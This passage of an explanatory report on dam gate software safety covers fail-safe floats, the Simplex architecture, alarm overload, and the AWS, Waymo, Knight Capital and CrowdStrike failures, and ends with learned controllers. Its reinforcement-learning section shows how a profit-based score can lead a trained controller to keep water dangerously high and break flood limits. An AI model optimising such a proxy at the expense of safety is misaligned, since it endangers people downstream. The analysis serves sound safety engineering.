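The table compares four heights for the float. The second column assumes the program works as its two teams designed it. The third uses the teams' flood, in which the inflow jumps from 50 to 450 cubic metres a second. The last assumes that the program freezes during that flood with the outflow at 50, and that one gate then sticks, so the other two can pass only 400.

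| Height of the float above the ordinary level | Smallest jump in inflow that lifts it (cubic metres a second) | Extra flow it sends downstream (cubic metres a second) | Time until water passes over the dam if one gate sticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 220 | 490 | 10 hours |
| 1.0 metre | 317 | 400 | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 1.2 metres | 349 | 350 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 1.4 metres | 378 | 280 | 15 minutes |

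If all three gates open, even the highest float saves the dam, because the water rises only another 6.5 centimetres after lifting the float. A lower float gives staff more time to free a stuck gate, but smaller floods lift it, and it releases more water at once. Even at 1.4 metres, the surge is about as large as the one that killed two men at Cleveland Dam.

A height of 1.2 metres would make sense if staff can reach the dam within two hours. The owner could also set the gates to open over an hour instead of 15 minutes, which would be safer for the anglers. With the program frozen, the water would then peak four centimetres below the top, but only if all three gates worked. The owner also has to weigh the danger to the anglers against that of the dam breaking, which would send far more water down the same river.

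### Limits on the gates, and spillways without gates

The owner can also limit how much of the dam the program controls. If the program can move only one gate, a wrong command can raise the outflow from 50 to at most 200 cubic metres a second, instead of 600. But in the teams' flood, the reservoir would still gain 250 cubic metres a second with that gate fully open, and fill in three hours and twenty minutes. An operator would have to open another gate before then, and Braskereidfoss shows the danger of relying on one operator to act. Another safeguard, the limit on how fast the gates open, contributed to the invented dam's accident.

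A spillway without gates needs no sensor, power or command, because water flows over a low part of the dam as soon as the reservoir is high enough. Most of the world's dams have ungated spillways, according to Practical Engineering, a series of engineering videos. The flow over the spillway grows only as the reservoir rises, and the reservoir stops rising when as much water leaves as arrives. An ungated spillway therefore can't release water faster than the flood brings it in at its peak, whereas a gated spillway can do so even on a dry day.

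The cost is space. Engineers can estimate the flow over a smooth crest, in cubic metres a second, as roughly

2 × length × depth^1.5

If the water over the crest can be only 0.3 metres deep, the invented dam would need a crest about 1,200 metres long to pass 400 cubic metres a second. If the water could be a metre deep, 200 metres would be enough, but the crest could be only half a metre above the ordinary water level. Smaller floods would then spill over it, and nobody could hold the water back while people left the river. Raising the dam would avoid this but would be expensive.

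### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

An engineer can let a complicated program run a dam and still rely on a simple one for safety. In the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, a high-performance controller normally gives the commands, but a safety monitor can hand control to a simpler, safe controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment, and that they must design a new switching rule for each system.

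In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) introduces the idea with a program that sorts a list. Nobody has proved that the fast, complicated version is correct, but there is a slower version with a proof. A third program stops the fast one from adding, removing or changing items, and checks that the resulting list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, the slow program sorts it instead, so the final result is always correct, no matter who wrote the fast program.

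Checking a gate command is harder, because the best opening may be unknown. But the monitor only has to check whether the simple controller could still keep the dam safe after the command, and it allows any command that passes. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that an older and simpler one can handle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller does not have to do everything the complex one does. It can therefore be small enough to verify.

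At the invented dam, the complex program might take account of weather forecasts and electricity prices. The simple controller would just raise the outflow by 100 cubic metres a second per hour until the water stopped rising. The room it needs below the top of the dam depends on the gap between inflow and outflow:

room needed, in metres = 9 × (gap / 1,000)²

A gap of 200 needs 0.36 metres of room, and a gap of 400 needs 1.44. In the teams' flood, the reservoir starts with 1.5 metres of room and loses 1.2 centimetres a minute, so the monitor would hand over control within five minutes. The simple controller would start opening the gates before the ten-minute wait ended, and the dam would hold even if nobody had noticed the interaction. For gaps above 408, the controller could not keep the water below the top without breaking the speed limit, so the owner has to decide in advance when the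 controller may break it.

The monitor also has to measure the gap quickly. It could calculate the gap from how fast the water rises, but a wave that lifts the sensor by one centimetre in a minute would look like a gap of 333 cubic metres a second. The second team made the program wait because of waves. A gauge on the river upstream might help. Otherwise the monitor has to allow for errors. If its estimate may be 50 cubic metres a second too low, it must treat a gap of 350 as 400 and take over with 1.44 metres of room left instead of 1.10. The monitor would then take over in many floods that the complex program could have managed better.

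*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in other systems. Limits worked out in advance need little computing but may make the monitor switch too early. A monitor that calculates possible futures while the system runs can be less cautious, but the calculation takes more time. A dam's monitor usually has more time for this than an aircraft's because the water usually rises over minutes or hours.

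Mehmood and colleagues (2021) point out that the original Simplex design is safe only if both the monitor and the simple controller are correct. In their version, the monitor checks a sequence of backup commands in advance and stores it, so the monitor still needs a proof but the simple controller does not. Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, argues for the Simplex approach because proving all of a machine's control software correct is often impractical.

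### Warning people downstream

None of these devices helps an angler standing in the river when the gates have to open. Strong currents form within seconds of a gate opening, according to Hydro-Québec's *Safety near spillways*. At Cleveland Dam, an eyewitness saw the water rise about three metres in three minutes. The case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)* adds that parts of the canyon below have nearly vertical walls, so some people could not simply climb out.

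Suppose the invented dam has a siren that sounds when the water has risen one metre, and a float that opens the gates at 1.2 metres. If the program freezes in the teams' flood, people have almost 17 minutes after the siren to leave the river before the gates start to open. If the inflow is 600 cubic metres a second, the most the gates can pass, they have 12 minutes. Someone would still have to walk the riverbank to check whether 12 minutes is long enough.

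A siren also has to sound rarely enough to keep people's attention. Metro Vancouver considered a warning system after an unexpected release in 2002 but decided against it because of technical problems. In wet months the gate at Cleveland Dam moved almost continuously, so people would soon have ignored a siren that sounded with every movement. A siren linked to fast rises in the river would sound less often, but might sound too late for people close to the dam.

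### Whether safeguards cause new accidents

Charles Perrow objected to safety devices because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system. Some of the drum-gate incidents support him. At Rock Creek Dam in California in 2016, debris blocked a rack that protected the gates' water intake, which caused both gates to open fully even though all the equipment worked as designed. Some owners have filled drum gates with foam to keep them from sinking, but the Bureau of Reclamation notes that this makes the gates harder to inspect and maintain.

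The history of Cleveland Dam does not show that newer equipment made an accident more likely, because the gate had opened unexpectedly under the old mechanical control in 2001. Metro Vancouver then replaced that control with an electronic one, and after a release in 2002 it added duplicate sensors and more alarms. A programming error in the control system later led to the fatal release of 2020.

Safeguards can also make people less suspicious. In December 1985, a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn after treatment with the Therac-25. AECL had just modified the machine and claimed that this made it at least 100,000 times safer. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, because of the new safety devices, the staff had not believed the patient had received an overdose. AECL also rejected the possibility, less than a month before the first overdose at Tyler.

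Another form of the objection is that people use up the extra safety by operating closer to the limit. At the invented dam, the owner might decide the float makes it safe to keep the reservoir 0.3 metres higher and generate more electricity. The float would then be only 0.9 metres above the ordinary level, so this emergency device would operate in smaller floods, after a jump in inflow of 300 cubic metres a second instead of 349. Taum Sauk fits this pattern, since its owner relied on instruments and filled the reservoir to within a foot of the wall's lowest point. But nobody can show that the owner would have left more room without the backup probes.

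These cases show that safeguards can cause accidents, but not that they cause more than they prevent. The accidents they prevent are harder to count, because the only trace may be a blown fuse. If the hospitals with Therac-20s had investigated every blown fuse, somebody might have found the software fault before the first patient at Tyler was injured. Owners should treat each activation of a safeguard as a failure that needs explaining, even if nothing bad happened.

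Perrow's objection also applies less to simple safeguards. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* argues for keeping the safety system apart from ordinary control, and questions whether dividing one program into modules is enough. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises a similar argument by Sha that adding different versions of a program can make a system more or less reliable, and that designers need a simple, reliable core to keep the critical functions working. The float has few parts, whereas a second program that duplicated all the first one's work would double the code that could contain a fault.

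### Checking that a safeguard is independent

Suppose the gate program fails in one flood out of 1,000 and the float in one out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one flood out of 100,000. But if water also reaches the gate motors in one flood out of 10,000 and disables both the program and the float, both fail in about one flood out of 9,000. Making the float ten times more reliable would hardly change that rate, so the owner would do better to protect the motors.

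A reviewer can look for such shared causes by tracing each device from the gate back to its sensor and marking everything that appears on both paths. The float has its own sensor and no software, but it uses the same gates, motors and power supply as the program. A separate generator above flood level would remove the shared power supply. Hobbs and Azavedo recommend assessing the whole chain from incoming data to gate movement, including maintenance and the people involved.

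Two copies of the same device can still share a design fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends devices that use different methods or sensors, because they have fewer faults in common. If the simple and complex controllers share a computer, Sha says engineers must also verify that faults in the complex program cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always gets to run in time.

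Staff can then test the float on a calm day by disconnecting the program, lifting the float by hand and checking that the gates begin to move. They also need to measure the float's height against the lowest point of the dam, because the hand test would have succeeded even at Taum Sauk.

For this dam equipment, Ballard and Lewin suggested targets of about one failure in 1,000 demands for a well-designed standby system and one in 10,000 for a high-integrity safety system. Some existing gates may fall far short of those targets, since the American estimate for a single gate is one failure in ten.

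At Braskereidfoss, DNV recommended an automatic regulator that would open the floodgates if the water rose above its permitted level and the operators did not act. It also suggested sending critical alarms directly to staff on duty, so that at least two independent safeguards could get the gates opened. Hafslund Eco Vannkraft told the Norwegian regulatory authority in 2023 that it planned to install the automatic regulator and emergency lifting gear, and to protect the generators and gatehouses from flooding. The authority had approved a reassessment of the dam, with conditions, seven months before the accident. The company now considers the way that reassessment dealt with whether the gates would work "somewhat inadequate".

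In 2021, Metro Vancouver installed an emergency override for the gate at Cleveland Dam and put up temporary alarms, signs and fences. It scheduled the permanent warning system for 2025 and 2026, along with any changes recommended by a reliability study of the dam. *Drum gates are complex mechanical systems* advises other dam owners to test their control systems regularly and to add alarms that respond to how fast the reservoir level changes. At the invented dam, such an alarm could have alerted the operator long before the water reached the float.

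## Running and changing the program among people and other programs

Suppose the owner of the invented dam removes the ten-minute wait. The dam now survives the teams' flood with six centimetres to spare. Over the following decades, mud fills the shallow edges of the reservoir, and the water surface shrinks by 5%, from 2 million to 1.9 million square metres. The same flood would now raise the water by 1.52 metres instead of 1.44, enough to flow over the top of the dam. The program has not changed, but the assumption behind it about the reservoir's surface area is no longer true.

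Mud collects slowly, but the operators' skills, the gate program and the other programs that exchange data with it can all change much faster.

### What automation leaves to the operator

A designer who automates a job leaves people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why these tasks can be harder than the original job. At a dam, the operators must watch the program and take over when it cannot handle the conditions.

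Operators need practice to take over from a program. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought an industrial process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so someone who has only watched a gate program for ten years may handle the gates like a beginner. When the operator does take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than usual.

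An operator also needs to know what has been happening. According to Bainbridge, people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. At the invented dam, the reservoir takes about two hours to fill in the teams' flood if the gates don't move, so an operator could spend half an hour catching up. A reservoir a tenth of the size would overflow in about 12 minutes, before the operator had finished.

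Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

The program can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If one gate at the invented dam gradually jams, the program can open the other two further and keep the water at its target level. The operator sees a normal level until a flood requires all three gates. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual movements as well as unusual levels, and to fail obviously.

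Her remedies include letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommends teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies rather than running an experiment. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where the same problems persist. Bainbridge's argument does not show that automation causes more accidents than it prevents, since a program may prevent more accidents in ordinary floods than the operators' lost practice causes. But "the operator will take over" is an assumption, and an owner can test it with a timed, unannounced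 drill.

### When alarms arrive faster than people can answer them

Suppose an operator needs two minutes to read an alarm, find its cause and respond, and so can handle 30 alarms an hour. If the operator watches 20 dams and a storm makes each one send four alarms an hour, 80 arrive every hour. After three hours, 150 are waiting, and an operator who takes them in order will reach the newest one five hours after it arrived. The operators at Braskereidfoss missed its alarms on a similar night, when a storm was setting off many others.

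Under EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in normal running, and more than one a minute is unacceptable. The rate can be far higher in an emergency. In the last eleven minutes before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, or 25 a minute, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

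Adding alarms can therefore make a dam less safe, even if each new alarm is useful. Bainbridge warned that large numbers of flashing red lights would confuse operators more than help them. Designers can group alarms that share a cause, put the most urgent first and remove those that require no action. They should count the alarms in a simulated regional storm, because a count from an ordinary week will be misleadingly low.

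### How two copies of a program emptied an address record

Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to Amazon's DynamoDB database in northern Virginia. Engineers had partly checked the database's design with TLA+. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a service's name into the numerical addresses of its computers.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the company, Amazon Web Services, keeps these addresses up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists which computers should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect, so that one breakdown cannot stop the updates. Before an Enactor starts, it checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, events happened in this order:

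1. One Enactor checked its plan and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor picked up one of the newer plans and quickly applied it everywhere.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
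6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this left the address record empty.
7. With the active plan gone, no Enactor could apply another one, and engineers had to repair the record by hand.

This is a race condition, like the one in the Therac-25. Each rule was sensible alone, but the check relied on an Enactor finishing soon after it started, and the clean-up relied on very old plans being out of use. The long delay made both assumptions false. Repeating the check as part of each update would have stopped the Enactor from restoring the old plan, and blocking the deletion of any plan in use would have stopped the clean-up from emptying the record.

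The fault was in the design before that night, but only a rare delay could trigger it. A model checker could have found the sequence of events if its model let an Enactor pause at any point. The earlier TLA+ work would have helped only if it had also covered the programs that manage the addresses.

### Overload that continues after its cause has gone

Engineers restored the address record at 2:25 a.m., after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the wider disruption lasted until that afternoon. Another AWS program manages the physical computers that run customers' software. It holds a temporary lease on each computer and renews it by checking the computer every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases ran out during the outage.

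When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to set up new leases across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before the program could finish them, and they went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says that engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 they began limiting new work and restarting some of the machines, which cleared the queues. The program had restored all the leases by 5:28, three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

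In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes a vulnerable system into overload, and some effect then keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general account of these failures, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) also describes them.

A brief power cut could leave a control centre for many dams overloaded even after the power returns and every part works. Suppose the centre's computer can process 100 messages a second and the dams send 80. If a dam gets no reply within a few seconds, it sends the message once more. A power cut then stops the computer for one minute. When it restarts, thousands of messages are waiting, so every reply is late and every dam sends each message twice. The computer now receives 160 messages a second, so the queue grows by 60 messages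 a second and the operators see older and older water levels.

If the dams sent only 40 messages a second, the computer would recover. Even with every message sent twice, only 80 would arrive each second, and the queue would shrink by 20 a second. A backlog of 4,800 messages, the most that could build up in that minute, would clear in four minutes. The system is therefore vulnerable at any load between 50 and 100 messages a second. It runs normally at those loads until something disturbs it, so a test on an ordinary day would not reveal the problem.

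Bronson and colleagues regard the loop that sustains the overload as the root cause, because many different triggers can start it. Brooker (2021) writes on his blog that this view isn't controversial. At the control centre, a spare power supply would remove only one trigger. If the computer processed the newest reading from each dam and discarded older ones, a backlog from any cause would do little harm.

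Engineers have started to look for these loops in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines the mathematics of queues with simulators to predict when a service is vulnerable. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) deliberately causes faults and links their effects to find self-sustaining chains. Both still depend on what the engineers put into the model or the tests. Bronson and colleagues (2021) called protecting systems against unknown metastable failures an open problem.

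Safeguards added to the disruption at AWS. An automatic health check tested newly started computers before their network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment therefore alternately failed and passed the check, and the system repeatedly took it out of service and brought it back. This put more load on the health checks and delayed them, which led another safeguard to remove even more equipment. The connection errors stopped after engineers switched off that second safeguard. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity such a check can remove, much as the owner of the invented dam could let the program control only one gate.

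### Failures between programs that each follow their specification

The AWS outage began inside one system. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) studied failures between separate systems, where each system meets its own specification but the two specifications conflict.

They first read 55 public reports of cloud outages: 20 from Google, 20 from Microsoft Azure and 15 from AWS. Eleven of the outages, or 20%, came from such disagreements. These eleven lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services.

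At Google, a monitor that was no longer registered once reported a value of zero for the system that identifies users. A second program, which divides up computing capacity, treated the zero as a forecast of no demand and cut that system's share, causing an outage that affected YouTube and Gmail. A gate program could make the same error if a river gauge sent a zero when switched off.

The outage reports gave few technical details, so Tang and colleagues also examined failures in seven widely used open-source programs. They randomly sampled 360 of the 1,428 serious reports that named at least two of the programs, and found 120 failures of this kind.

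| What the programs disagreed about | Share of the 120 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data they exchanged | 51% | A storage program gave the size of compressed files as −1, but the program that read them accepted only sizes of zero or more. |
| Settings and monitoring | 32% | Two programs used different settings to decide how much computing capacity to hand out. |
| Control of each other's work | 17% | One program repeated its request every half second, but the other needed longer to answer and received thousands of requests. |

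The 20% figure comes from outages that companies chose to report publicly, which are usually the most severe, and the researchers had to judge the causes from short accounts. The table covers only reports that named two programs, so its shares show what these disagreements are about but not how common they are.

Developers rarely test for such failures. Only 6% of the integration tests for Spark, one of the seven programs, involved another system. Tang and colleagues built a tool to test Spark together with Hive, another of the seven, and found 15 new disagreements, nine of which the developers acknowledged. Many disagreements are thus easy to find by running both programs together. A dam owner can test the gate program together with the real flood-forecasting program, including the values that the forecaster sends when it has no data.

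### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat dark lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in so quickly that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

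KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars stopped for at least two minutes. The Voice of San Francisco mentions almost 1,600 stoppages, so KQED's figure may count some cars more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline for emergency services waited on hold for 53 minutes.

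Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. KQED reports that by March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That is enough if cars in different places need help at different times, but in a power cut hundreds of cars need it at once. If 1,500 cars had requested confirmation at the same time and each answer had taken a minute, the last car would have waited more than 20 minutes. The stops were actually spread over a longer period, so this is only a rough illustration.

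The company reports 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers have in San Francisco. Even if that is right, the figure is an average over mostly ordinary days, so it doesn't measure how the fleet behaves when every car faces the same problem. Similarly, the owner of 20 dams might require an operator to approve any large gate opening proposed by the gate program. This gives a useful second opinion at one dam, but in a regional storm 20 requests arrive at once, and the gates stay still while the requests wait for approval.

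Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also changed how it staffs emergencies, but at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives would not say how many staff it had added. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Since 1 July 2026, California law has required companies to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds. A dam's owner could set a similar limit for its control centre and test it during a simulated storm.

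### Knight Capital and the eighth server

In the cases so far, something around the program changed, but in the next two, people changed the program itself or its data. Such a change can break an assumption that another team relies on, as happened with Boeing's changes to MCAS. At Knight Capital, a US stock trading firm, the assumptions were nine years old.

Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to stock exchanges, often in several smaller pieces. On 1 August 2012 it sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US financial regulator, traces the problem to these changes:

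| When | What Knight did | Why it seemed harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code in SMARS | Nobody planned to use it again. |
| 2005 | Moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg | Power Peg was out of use. |
| 2012 | Made new code respond to the setting that had once switched on Power Peg | The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg. |
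| From 27 July 2012 | Installed the new code on seven of SMARS's eight servers, because a technician missed one | Nobody realised that a server was missing. |

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same setting switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter to stop it. SMARS bought and sold more than 397 million shares while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

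The staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. But new orders still arrived with the setting switched on, so these servers started running Power Peg too. Going back to the old program made the problem worse because the orders had changed since Knight last used that program.

Knight had installed the new code gradually over several days, but this could not test how the servers would handle the new orders because the stock exchange's new trading scheme did not start until 1 August. Knight had a later chance to catch the mistake that morning, when its system sent staff 97 emails between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff did not generally read them as they arrived.

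The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the loss. It also found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check could have stopped the program even if nobody knew about Power Peg. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop trading. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

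### CrowdStrike and the twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches Windows computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the operating system's kernel, where a serious error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules that crashed computers around the world. Ten days later, the number online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

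CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the company added a new type of detection rule in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that passed data to the rules supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because the first rules, like all 12 automated test cases, accepted any value in the last field and so never needed to read it.

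One of the rules sent on 19 July looked for a particular value in field 21. A checking program approved it, because that program also relied on the definition and expected 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the software tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

The checker and the rule both matched the definition, so comparing them could not reveal that the definition was wrong. Running the new rule once in the real software could have revealed the error. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule this way, checks the number of inputs when it builds the software, and prevents the software from reading past the end of the list.

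The company stresses that these rules are configuration data, not code. It tests new versions of the software extensively, partly for Microsoft's certification, but it released the rules through a shorter process because it has to keep up with attackers. Either kind of change can crash a computer. At the invented dam, the speed limit, the wait and the ordinary water level may be numbers in a settings file, and editing one of them can send water over the dam just as changing the code can.

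### Making the next change

An owner who wants to change a gate program can release the change in stages, rehearse undoing it, and review the hazards again. Each step catches some mistakes that the others miss.

In a **staged release**, the owner first installs the new version in a few places, watches it and then extends it to more. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases after its July 2024 failure. They would probably have limited the damage, because affected computers crashed soon after they received the rule. Staging works less well for rare problems. If a fault crashes one computer in 1,000 each day, the company has to watch about 3,000 computers for a day to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

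A dam provides far fewer opportunities. With five floods a year, a one-month trial has only about a one in three chance of including one. The owner can also run the new version beside the old one, with the new version's commands disconnected from the gates, and feed both versions data from past and simulated floods. Every difference between their commands should be one the designers intended.

A small first stage also misses problems that appear only at full scale. Help requests from ten Waymo cars would not have created a backlog. During a rollout, old and new versions also run side by side, as they did at Knight. If the upper of two dams on a river gets the new program first, someone has to check that the old program at the lower dam can handle the new program's water releases.

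Staff should practise switching back to the old version of a program, using current inputs and during a simulated flood. For example, a new gate program might store gate openings as percentages, while the old one reads them as centimetres. If a four-metre gate were half open, the new program would store 50, and the old program would read this as 50 centimetres instead of two metres. Staff who rehearsed only with the gates closed would not see this mistake, because zero means the same in both versions.

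Reversing a change can't undo harm that has already happened. A reversal that takes 30 minutes is useful at the invented dam but would come too late at a reservoir a tenth of the size, where an independent float would have to protect the dam. It could also come too late for people in the river, who may have only minutes.

In a fresh hazard review for each change, the reviewer asks which assumptions the change affects and who else relies on them. Suppose the owner, having removed the wait, wants to keep the reservoir ten centimetres higher to generate more electricity. The program does not change, but the room below the top of the dam shrinks from 1.5 to 1.4 metres. The largest sudden jump in inflow that the dam can survive falls from 408 to 394 cubic metres a second, so the teams' flood, which has a jump of 400, would now pass over the dam.

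At Knight, such a review might have shown that Power Peg still responded to the old setting. But Knight already intended to delete Power Peg, so the reviewer might well have approved the plan. A simpler, automated check could have caught the missed server by comparing the code on all eight servers before trading began. Maintenance needs a review too, since it can put a dam into conditions the designers never considered. The fatal release at Cleveland Dam happened during maintenance.

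The more changes there are, the less carefully people can review each one. If the gate program contains 40 design choices, a change to one of them has to be compared with the other 39. Ten changes a year require 390 comparisons, and 200 changes require 7,800. AI coding tools can make it easy to write 200 changes, but people still need to find out what each one does to the river. An owner can limit changes to the number that reviewers have time to examine.

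Some reviews need a fixed date, because some changes, such as mud building up in a reservoir, happen without a change request. Without the wait, the invented dam survives the teams' flood only while its water surface covers at least 1.92 million square metres. If the approval includes that number, a surveyor who measures the reservoir every few years can tell the owner when the approval no longer holds.

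## Judging a program that contains a learned model or an AI agent

A learned component gets its behaviour from training data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Koo, Moradvandi and colleagues (2025), in *Flood control of reservoir systems*, built one for Daecheong, a large reservoir in South Korea. They already had a program that planned six hours of water releases during a flood, but each plan took nearly ten minutes to make. They ran the program on simulated versions of 22 past floods and trained a neural network to copy its plans.

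A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds it an example, compares its answer with the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the two answers closer. After many thousands of adjustments, the Daecheong network could produce a plan in less than a second.

### A part without a specification

Nobody wrote down what the Daecheong network should do for each combination of readings. A reviewer could print out all of its tens of thousands of numbers without finding a rule such as "open the gates above this level". Testers can compare the network with the program it copied, but that program may also be wrong. They can also check a few properties that somebody writes separately, such as "the outflow is never negative".

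Some learned controllers are easier to read. Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues trained one for 14 sea gates in Denmark (*Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, 2026). It is a decision tree, a series of tests on water levels and wind that leads to an action. A person can follow any branch, but the tree doesn't show why the action changes at the levels it does.

Retraining is also harder to review than a code edit. When a programmer changes one design choice in an ordinary gate program, a reviewer can compare that choice with the others. Retraining can change every number in a network, so the reviewer has to test the whole network again.

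### Training a controller to sell electricity

Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. The controller tries actions in a simulator, the simulator scores each result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A computer has to be able to calculate the score, so the score is only a proxy for what the owner wants.

Suppose all the water leaving the invented dam falls 20 metres to drive turbines. At 90% efficiency, an ordinary flow of 50 cubic metres a second generates about 77,000 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $3.9 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. Keeping the reservoir one metre higher increases the drop by 5% and earns about $190,000 more a year. But it also leaves the water only 0.5 metres below the top of the dam, instead of 1.5. Because the gates can only open so fast, the largest sudden jump in inflow the dam can survive falls from 408 to about 235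 cubic metres a second, even if they start opening immediately.

The owner trains a controller on 30 years of records. The controller's score is the money from electricity, minus $5 million each time water passes over the dam. If a jump above 235 comes once in 50 years on average, there is a 55% chance that the records contain none. Training would then favour keeping the water high, because that earns more and never leads to the penalty in those records.

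Even with perfect records, the dangerous controller would still score higher, because over 50 years high water would bring in more than $9 million extra and lead to about one $5 million penalty. The owner would have to set a larger penalty or, better, forbid the controller to raise the water above a fixed level.

*State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill, as Taum Sauk did. Every hour, the learned controller pumps, releases water or waits, and the researchers judge it by its profit. The simulator gives the controller the reservoir's current level, whereas the program at Taum Sauk received a false reading. The controller's profit in the simulator is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a loose sensor.

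*DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) tries to build a safe range for stored water into the planner's score. If the water leaves this preset range, the simulated year ends and the planner gets no score for the remaining days. The penalty is heavy in the first month, but there is none on the last day because no days remain.

Choosing a controller by its total score can also mean choosing one that controls floods worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Reservoir Operation and Flood Risk Mitigation* (Sseguya and Jun, 2025) compared controllers trained by three methods, using 30 years of daily records from the Soyang River Dam in South Korea. The controller with the highest total score broke the flood-control limit six times, while the other two broke it once each. None exceeded the reservoir's total capacity.

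Kristjansen and colleagues weighted safety so heavily that their score penalises one minute with the water outside its safe range as much as 50,000 gate changes. When they tried smaller weights, the worst controller spent about 0.55% of the time outside the range, or about 24 minutes in three days. The other weights set how much a waiting boat matters compared with migrating fish or worn machinery. They call this choice "a political matter", and at a dam, too, it should be made by someone who answers to the people affected, not by whoever runs the training.

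### Floods that are missing from the training data

In three test floods like those it had trained on, the Daecheong network kept the peak water level an average of 18 centimetres lower than the program it had copied. But it changed the planned releases about 927 times per flood, compared with 49 for the program.

Koo and colleagues then started one flood with the water level 0.95 metres below the lowest in the training data. The network's output was an outflow of minus 844 cubic metres a second, which would mean moving water from the river back into the reservoir. It had apparently learned to reduce the outflow when the water was below target, and it kept reducing it past zero.

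Such a low start was realistic, because one flood in their records had begun with the water almost three metres lower than that. They had left low starts out of the training because they expected operators with a better planning tool to keep the reservoir fuller. So the network's safety depended on an assumption about how people would run the reservoir.

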